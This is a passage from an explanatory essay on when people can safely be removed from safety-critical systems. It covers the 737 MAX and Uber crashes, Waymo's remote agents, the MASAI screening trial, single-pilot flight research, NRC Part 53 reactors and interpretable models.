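The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training, which costs more than other kinds, for MAX pilots. Airlines have to pay for simulator sessions and lose their pilots' time, so a plane that doesn't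 require them is easier to sell.

The committee also cites an internal email from June 2013 about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function called speed trim, to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to check designs on its behalf agreed with the plan. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought that the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

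More training might not have prevented either crash. A simulator session that never mentioned MCAS would have taught pilots little about it. Investigators also raised questions about Lion Air's maintenance, including photographs supposedly of the sensor repair that turned out to show a different plane. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is a political document as well as an investigation. The committee notes that Boeing suggested the plane's certification had complied with FAA regulations. Boeing also acknowledged mistakes and said that it had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). In January 2020, it agreed to support simulator training before pilots flew the MAX again.

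### Which savings the investigators documented

The investigators' records support blaming cost for some of the bad decisions in these two cases, but not for others.

| Decision | Reason on record | Did anyone record saving time or money as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber tests with one operator per car | It could run more test vehicles, and a tablet simplified the notes | Yes, in effect |
| Uber switches off Volvo's emergency braking | The two radar systems might interfere | No |
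| Uber holds off hard braking for one second | The car might brake for false alarms | No |
| Uber rarely reviews recordings of operators | None given | No |
| Boeing describes MCAS as part of an older function | To avoid certification requirements and effects on training | Yes, in effect |
| Boeing lets MCAS act on one sensor | It assumed pilots could handle a malfunction | Not for this decision |

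It is hard to tell whether Uber made its decision about the Volvo brakes to save time or for purely technical reasons. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together. The problem was solvable, and one can infer that Uber did not want to spend the time on it earlier. But the NTSB found only a technical reason, and engineers sometimes leave a problem unsolved because they think another safeguard, in Uber's case the operator, covers it.

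The same inference is possible for Boeing's decision to use a single sensor. Comparing two sensors would have taken extra design work, and a more complicated system might have attracted more questions from the regulator. The committee documented general pressure to cut costs and a wish to avoid training requirements, but it attributed the single sensor to false assumptions about what pilots could do.

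Those assumptions may matter more than the motives. In both cases, engineers accepted a weaker machine because they counted on a person to step in, while decisions about staffing, information or training made that person less likely to succeed. An engineer can argue sensibly for reducing the braking because an operator is watching, and a manager can argue sensibly for removing the second operator because the car drives well, but together the two decisions weaken both safeguards.

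### One agent for every 43 cars

Uber went from two people per car to one. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has nobody at the wheel. In *Advice, not control* (February 2026), Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The comparison with Uber is only rough, because Uber was testing an unfinished system and Waymo's agents have a different job.

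Waymo's remote agents answer questions from the driving software but do not watch the cars. When the software cannot interpret a situation, it sends a question to an agent, who looks at the car's sensor data and answers. The software then decides whether to use the answer. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software usually resolves the question by itself. A US-based team also deals with crashes and emergency services. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

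This arrangement is like a pump that calls a nurse when its readings do not make sense, whereas the earlier nurses approved each dose or watched the pump. The nurse can help with problems the pump detects, but if the pump makes an error it does not detect, it does not call, and the nurse catches none of those errors. In a robotaxi, only the passengers are in a position to notice such an error as it happens, and many trips between rides have no passengers.

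In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one agent for 43 cars is enough.

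Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote agents abroad. They make up half of its remote workforce and work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, as well as advise it. Waymo says its US emergency team could move a stopped car a short distance at 2 miles per hour, but has never done so outside training.

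The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also collected figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The table shows one-way delays in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | – |
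| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 45 miles per hour travels about six metres, can make remote driving dangerous. But they acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote *advice*. The extra tenth of a second to the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look and answer, and it hardly matters if the car is standing still. Such a delay would matter much more for Tesla, whose staff can steer, but Tesla did not disclose its figure.

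Agents who work far away may also know less about the area. An agent who has never driven in Texas, for example, may not know when state law requires cars to stop for a school bus. But the only wrong answer that investigators have publicly described did not come from abroad.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so traffic was legally required to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the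 bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped the car correctly, but the human agent's answer led it to commit a violation. Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Either explanation looks unlikely because the agent was in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its agents abroad, although the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A rushed agent, a poor camera angle or a badly worded question could have produced the same answer.

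Remote agents explain only part of the problem with school buses. By December 2025, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update software that could let them pass a stopped bus after slowing down or stopping. It had finished installing the update in November, but the cars kept passing stopped buses. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on March 25.

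On November 6, 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents happened after the update. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations and schools in Austin recorded 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no ticket involving a school bus since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Later changes may have fixed the problem, but schools were also closed for much of the summer.

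The public record does not show how many of these cars requested help from an agent. If most did, Waymo needs better answers from its agents. If most did not, the software failed to detect its own errors, and hiring more agents would not help.

### When questions arrive faster than answers

The number of agents matters most when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one question per hour and each question takes an agent one minute. The question rate and the answer time are invented, because Waymo does not publish the real figures. The cars would then send 50 questions a minute and keep 50 of the 70 agents busy on average.

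Now suppose the rate rises to two questions per car per hour. The cars send 100 questions a minute, but 70 agents can answer only 70. The queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than four minutes. If the rate then falls back to normal, the agents can answer only 20 more questions a minute than arrive, so they need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

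In normal conditions, 20 of the 70 agents are idle, and a manager who wants to save money will notice them. According to a standard formula for call centres, if questions arrive at random, about one in 200 has to wait for a free agent when there are 70 agents. With 55, nearly four in ten would have to wait. Most of those waits would be short, about 12 seconds on average, so the manager may well decide that the service is still good and that the smaller staff saves money every day. But on the rare day when something goes wrong across the city and the rate of questions doubles, the queue would reach 450 cars after ten minutes instead of 300.

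In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo announced a software update to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

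The power cut caused many requests at once, which the formula for random arrivals does not account for. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will underestimate how many people it needs on a bad day. Waymo responded by making its cars send requests less often. This shortens the queue, but it is safe only if the cars usually make the right decision in the cases where they no longer send a request.

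According to Waymo's figures, its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, and 70 agents are on duty around the clock. Those agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so there are about 34 rides per agent per hour. If every ride led to one question that took a minute, the agents would be busy a little over half the time. They could not keep up if the average ride led to two such questions.

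The fleet is also growing, and Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand it to 20,000 vehicles. Waymo would then need about 470 agents on duty to keep February's ratio of agents to cars. With 70, it could answer a one-minute question from each car once every 4.8 hours, compared with once every 43 minutes in February. That might be enough if better software reduces how often cars need help, so a fall in the number of agents per car is not by itself evidence of worse oversight.

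### What the companies say in reply

The companies dispute that remote staff secretly drive their cars. Waymo says that its software stays in charge of the driving and can reject the advice its agents give. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. Several added that a car that loses contact with its agent will usually pull over and stop.

The claim that agents do not drive seems accurate for Waymo, and it answers part of the concern about delays. Because the car handles its own braking, an agent in Michigan or Manila does not need to react in a fraction of a second. The claim is less reassuring about agents' wrong answers. The software requests help when its confidence is low, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting an answer. In Austin, the car had stopped for the bus and could have stayed there, but it drove on after the agent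 answered "No".

Stopping is a good fallback in many situations, but not for the blood-pressure pump, since a patient may need the drug to stay alive. A stopped car can also block a road. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis got in the way of first responders. Someone also has to be able to move the car, and a firefighter cannot drive one that has no steering wheel. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that in July 2026 federal regulators allowed Zoox to charge for rides in such cars, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years.

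The companies' best argument is their safety record. Waymo's researchers have published comparisons in which its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. If those comparisons are right, passengers are safer in these cars than with an ordinary driver, however few agents are on duty. That matters more than staffing to someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi.

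Such comparisons depend on choosing a fair group of human drivers. Robotaxis are fairly new cars that keep to mapped areas, while the human average includes old cars and roads that robotaxis never use. People also fail to report many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Researchers can adjust for these differences, and they can reduce the reporting problem by comparing only crashes that injure someone.

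Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. US road crashes kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. If they were as dangerous as the average driver, one would expect about two deaths a year, and about one year in eight would have none. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet had a lower death rate than average would take about 300 million miles without a death. That is 75 weeks of driving at the current pace, and the software would probably change several times during that period.

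Crash counts also leave out violations that don't cause a crash. The car that passed the bus in Austin while children were boarding did not hit anything, so it does not worsen Waymo's crash rate. If a child had stepped out, the same decision could have been fatal. Regulators therefore need records of violations and near misses as well as crashes.

A good crash rate also reflects the whole operation, including the cars, the maps and the number of agents working at the time. It cannot show how much the agents contributed, or what would happen with half as many. Crash counts after a staffing cut would also be slow to reveal any harm. If a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year, chance alone will often move that number up or down by ten, so the company could not distinguish ten extra crashes a year caused by the cut from bad luck. By the time it had enough data to see the difference, it might have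 cut staff again.

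## When can people be taken out safely?

An organisation can safely take people out of a system if it has good evidence beforehand that the system will be at least as safe without them. Removing them first and then counting accidents, as a robotaxi company might, usually takes too long. Swedish researchers have found such evidence for breast screening with fewer radiologists. European researchers looked for similar evidence for cockpits with fewer pilots and did not find it. In the United States, a new rule lets companies use a nuclear reactor's design to argue that it would stay safe in an accident even if its operators did nothing.

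### How a trial can show equal safety

No experiment can show that two arrangements are exactly equally safe, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers instead decide in advance how much worse the new arrangement could be and still be acceptable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. They then divide the rate of harm under the new arrangement by the rate under the old one and calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. With a margin of 20%, the new arrangement passes if

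upper end of the interval < 1.20

Suppose a hospital lets the drug pumps on half of its wards run without a nurse's approval, and the ratio of overdoses on those wards to overdoses on the rest is 0.95. The pumps would pass if the interval around that ratio ran from 0.80 to 1.13, but fail if it ran from 0.60 to 1.50, because the data would then also fit a 50% increase in overdoses. Failing would mean that the hospital doesn't yet know whether the pumps are safe enough without a nurse's approval, not that it has shown they are dangerous.

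The width of the interval depends mainly on how many harmful events occur. If the two arrangements really are equally safe, the number of events that each group needs for an 80% chance of passing is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(1 + margin))²

where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a margin of 20%, this gives about 470 events in each group. A stricter margin requires many more. The choice of margin is a value judgement, and patients may not agree with researchers about how much extra risk is acceptable.

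### One radiologist instead of two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need only one reader. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the more suspicious scans, marks where the AI suspected cancer.

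Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the results on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
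| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers does not prove that screening became safer. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were *in situ* (they had not spread into the surrounding tissue), and some of those might never have harmed the woman. Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but by the end of the follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the standard group. The difference probably consists of cancers still undiscovered in the standard group and cancers that would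 never have caused symptoms, and only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each.

Interval cancers are a better measure of safety, because a cancer that a radiologist misses will often be found later as an interval cancer. The rate of interval cancers with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the trial's 20% margin and would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

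The trial passed because the AI-supported group did better than the standard group. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed. It would have needed 470 interval cancers per group, far more than it had, to pass reliably if the two arrangements were equally good.

At least one radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial does not support leaving the AI to read scans alone. It also tested one AI system at one screening centre. A hospital that buys different software would need its own evidence, and it might need new evidence if the supplier updates that software.

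Germany's PRAIM study was larger, but it is weaker evidence about removing people. Its 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 sites and chose when to use an AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, as Eisemann and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the scans they read with it may have differed from the others. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read a scan and how the AI had rated it, but they could not rule out other differences. PRAIM suggests that AI helps radiologists in everyday practice, but two radiologists still read every scan, so the study did not test removing one.

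### One pilot awake, one asleep

European rules generally require two pilots on commercial flights in jets or in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, for about two to two and a half hours at a time. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, examines whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

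The researchers described what a two-pilot crew does in about 25 situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They could not rely on accident counts because fatal accidents are so rare. At the 2022 rate of 0.11 per million flights, it would take more than four billion flights with each kind of crew to reach 470 fatal accidents. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The first, in an Airbus A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the second, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flying and equipment failures.

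A pilot flying alone has nobody to check their decisions. In the A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned to the cockpit. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's checks in general. Pilots can check their own work, but someone who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again.

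The sleeping pilot is also slow to become useful, because people are groggy after waking. Earlier studies suggest that this state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The project's own experiment did not find this effect, as crews in the A320 simulator dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

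A rule could require the woken pilot to wait before taking part in decisions. Most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following such a rule, and some called it unrealistic, especially when the woken pilot is the captain. Letting pilots decide when they are alert enough is not a good alternative, because people judge their own grogginess poorly.

Some emergencies may leave a sleeping pilot too little time to respond. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. The researchers could not say whether 15 seconds would be enough.

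The second pilot also notices when the first one is unwell. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that something was wrong with their colleague, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. No machine yet does this job equally well. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Software can check for unusual control inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods during cruise. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would discover a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague took in the study. Cargo flights also have no flight attendants.

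A companion report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *D-8 Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, a pilot would become incapacitated in about one of every nine million rest periods of two and a half hours. Milder problems seem to be far more common. Pilots who answered the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once in every 200 rest periods. The survey did not define the term, and their answers probably include cases of severe fatigue. But even if pilots overstated the rate a hundredfold, subtle incapacitation would still be hundreds of times more common than medical incapacitation.

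Flying alone may also make fatigue more likely. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. If flying alone does make pilots drowsier, sending the second pilot to rest raises the chance of a problem and removes the person most likely to notice it.

American accident data from 1980 to 1989 show how dangerous it can be to fly without a second pilot. Airline pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the risk of the new proposal, in which a second pilot would be on board and a modern autopilot would keep the aircraft stable until that pilot took over.

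The researchers also found that toilet breaks would be a problem. The pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that airlines already let pilots fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance, one pilot may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, so regulators evidently accept some of the same risks. However, the proposed rest periods are about three times as long, and a crew could plan several per flight.

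The manufacturers also did not provide details of the systems that would support the lone pilot, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well those systems would work. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is dangerous, but it still justifies keeping two pilots at the controls, because those who want to change a system that works this well should have to supply the evidence.

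The savings are also doubtful. The aim was to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots because the law limits how long each may be on duty. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless those limits change, and they found no sign of such a change. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

EASA has accepted the result and now concentrates on a "smart cockpit" for crews of two, with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if data from two-pilot flights show that the technology improves safety. This order makes sense because, while both pilots are awake, an airline can compare the monitor's alarms with what the other pilot notices to measure how often the monitor catches a problem, and that pilot can deal with the cases it misses.

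### Reactors that can cool themselves

At Three Mile Island, operators damaged the reactor by switching off pumps that were cooling it. One response is to train operators better and improve their displays. Another is to build a reactor that needs no pumps to stay cool.

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. A few hours later, this heat is roughly 1% of the reactor's full power. In a large plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 30 megawatts, which can melt the core if nothing removes it. A very small reactor of 10 megawatts would produce only 0.1 megawatts. With a suitable design, that heat can escape through the walls of the vessel into the surroundings without pumps, electricity or an operator. In many designs, the nuclear reaction also slows by itself as the core gets hotter.

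In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Part 53, a set of rules that companies may use to license any type of reactor. The rules took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The NRC (2026) said Part 53 would make licensing "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" while continuing to prioritise safety.

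Part 53 creates a class of plants called self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which face lighter rules for licensing their operators. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out the criteria. The plant must meet the NRC's safety limits in an accident without relying on anyone to act. A risk assessment and an analysis of which tasks the design gives to people and which to equipment must both confirm this. The backup layers of protection must not depend on important human actions. The safety features must keep working despite any credible human error, and an equipment failure must not require anyone to operate them by hand.

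The requirement about human error addresses the mistake made at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling. If operators cannot disable the cooling, the plant is protected when they make mistakes as well as when they are absent.

These plants would still have human operators, whom the NRC calls generally licensed reactor operators. They must complete training, pass examinations and be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are working. But they do not need the medical certification that other reactor operators need, and they do not apply to the NRC for individual licences. The company sends the NRC a list of their names once a year. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) put the saving at about $2 million for one facility. In *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the law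 firm Perkins Coie expects that lighter staffing could meaningfully reduce the operating costs of some small reactors. Part 53 also allows for staff to work from remote sites, according to the NRC's *Part 53*.

None of this relies on trust in AI. One commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the features that can protect a plant from human error. The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent design features or specially engineered protections. It also explained that what matters is whether a plant relies on its operator for safety, not how autonomous the plant is. The NRC has not ruled out software altogether, since applicants can meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. But if a plant can cool itself whatever its controls do, a company could let an AI run it from day to day without proving that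 the AI never makes a dangerous mistake. The company would have to prove much more if the plant needed the AI to respond correctly in an accident.

In a comment on the rule, someone from New York State wanted the new operators to have licences and medical checks similar to those of other reactor operators. The NRC replied that the new operators have no role in keeping the plant safe in an accident. That is true if the plant meets the criteria, so the NRC's argument depends on how well it checks the design.

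The industry wanted easier criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, proposed that a plant should qualify if it needs no human action for a fixed period, such as 72 hours. The NRC called such a limit arbitrary and insisted that the plant reach a safe final state by itself. A plant that was safe for three days but then needed someone to refill a tank would not qualify. Another commenter thought it was excessive to require training simulators for operators with no safety role, but the NRC kept that requirement.

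The NRC did relax one criterion. A commenter pointed out that the draft seemed to require every backup layer to work without people, which would be "excessive and likely impractical to achieve". The final version rules out only reliance on *important* human actions. The change avoids discouraging operators from helping, but it leaves the NRC to judge which actions are important.

The most serious objection, raised by one commenter, is that risk assessments have limited capabilities and cover an incomplete set of scenarios. The NRC answered that it would judge each application individually, which does not solve the problem. Passive cooling makes gaps in the assessment less dangerous because it removes heat regardless of why the reactor overheated. Designers still have to foresee what could stop the cooling itself, such as an earthquake that blocks airflow around the vessel.

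The rule still requires that operators be able to reach someone with an engineering or science degree when they face a situation their training and procedures do not cover. This seems a sensible compromise, since the plant's safety case must hold without the engineer, but the plant can still benefit from the help.

Part 53 has no track record, and Perkins Coie points out that the first applicants will have to prove their case without precedents. The NRC has also proposed a separate rule, Part 57, that would let companies design microreactors for remote or autonomous operation. Part 57 had apparently not become final by late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule at that time as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under a 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing.

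### What the removed person was doing

The MASAI researchers did not need a complete list of what the second radiologist contributed. If the second reader had been catching cancers in some way nobody had thought of, the number of interval cancers would have tended to rise without that reader. Rutten and colleagues had no comparable outcome to count, so they had to list the second pilot's functions and look for a substitute for each. Any function they overlooked would have had no substitute. Besides checking the instruments, the second pilot watches a colleague's health and takes over during a toilet break, and these functions are easy to forget.

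However, a trial can only detect effects that appear while it is running. Radiologists who read most scans alone have fewer chances to learn from a colleague who disagrees with them. If this gradually makes them less skilled, as some doctors fear, a two-year follow-up might not show it. A screening programme that adopts the new arrangement therefore has to keep counting interval cancers.

A system that would replace people should be compared with current practice, including its failures. In MASAI, standard double reading found 262 of the 355 cancers that doctors had diagnosed by the end of follow-up, or 74%. Requiring perfection would have ruled out AI-supported screening because of its 82 interval cancers, even though double reading had more. Crews of two also have lapses. Many pilots in the European survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. A new kind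 of reactor often has no current practice to compare it with, which is one reason to use fixed safety limits instead.

Safety also depends on what happens when an arrangement with fewer people fails. A self-cooling reactor can shut down and stay safe for as long as necessary. In MASAI, two radiologists still read the scans that the AI rated most suspicious, and a woman who noticed a lump after a clear result could see a doctor. This fallback is imperfect because a delay can allow a cancer to spread, but a few hours rarely make a difference. An aircraft over the Atlantic cannot stop, and its fallback is a person who may need half an hour to wake up fully.

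The blood-pressure pump is closer to the aircraft, because some patients need the drug to stay alive. A hospital that wants to stop asking nurses to approve each rate should begin by watching what they do at the bedside. They may notice a loose tube or a patient who has turned pale, as well as check the number on the screen. The hospital could install sensors for these problems while nurses still approve rates, and compare what the sensors detect with what the nurses notice. If overdoses are common enough to measure, it could then run a randomised trial.

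If they are too rare, the hospital could use the reactor designers' approach and fill the pump with so little of the drug that no error by the software or the nurse could deliver a fatal dose from one filling. But the pump would run out sooner, and somebody would have to be there to refill it.

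## Must a safety-critical model be understandable?

A safety-critical model does not need to be understandable if good tests cover the conditions in which people will use it and something else limits the harm from its mistakes. Many models don't meet both requirements, and then it matters who cannot understand the model and why. People use "black box" for at least three different problems.

### Secret, complicated or unpredictable

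Some models are secret because the companies that understand them don't tell anyone else how they work. Others are too complicated for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. Still others are unpredictable in conditions that differ from their training data.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complex for people to understand. Her main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company that makes it published it. A large neural network can be a black box even when anyone can download it, because it is too complex to understand.

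Even a simple, published model can be unpredictable. Anyone can read a rule that raises a drug dose when blood pressure falls, but they can't tell from the rule how often the pressure sensor will slip. Complexity makes this worse because it hides what the model has learned to rely on. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of x-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a model can become much less accurate in a hospital with different equipment.

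| Person | What they need to find out | What gets in the way most |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | What causes the model's errors and how to fix them | Complexity |
| Operator | Whether to accept this output now | Unpredictability |
| Investigator | What the model computed before the accident, and why | Secrecy and complexity |
| Person harmed | Whether the decision used wrong facts, and who is responsible | Secrecy |

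Theis and colleagues reviewed 48 articles on what people need to know about AI and found a similar division between developers, who need information about a model's internal operations, and end users, who need information about its results and behaviour. An operator may need to know more about the situation than about how the system works. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, staff needed to know where the fire was and didn't need to know how the smoke detector worked. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm system displayed the word "fire" without the exact location. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

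A person harmed by a secret model may be unable to find even a simple mistake. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. Secrecy can also hinder investigators. During the 2018 California wildfires, a company's secret model rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin complains that outsiders will never learn why.

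### The case for models that people can read

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose form is simple enough for people to follow. In her view, black-box models are usually unnecessary, and explanations added afterwards do not make them safe.

She compares COMPAS with a model that has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A computer found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

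share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ = 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect good simple models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. Such a model is not guaranteed to exist, though, and Rudin admits that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

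Rudin objects that most explanations of black-box models come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two always behaved identically, nobody would need the complicated one. Where they differ, the explanation is wrong about what the original model did. Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and used race as an input, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

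Other explanations leave too much out. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps don't show how the network used the highlighted parts of the image.

Rudin concludes that if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, one can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it. This is too strong for a designer, who can use an imperfect explanation as a lead and check it. It is more convincing for an operator, who has to act on a single case and cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in that case. The errors may also be concentrated in unusual cases, where the simpler model used to imitate the black box has the fewest examples to learn from.

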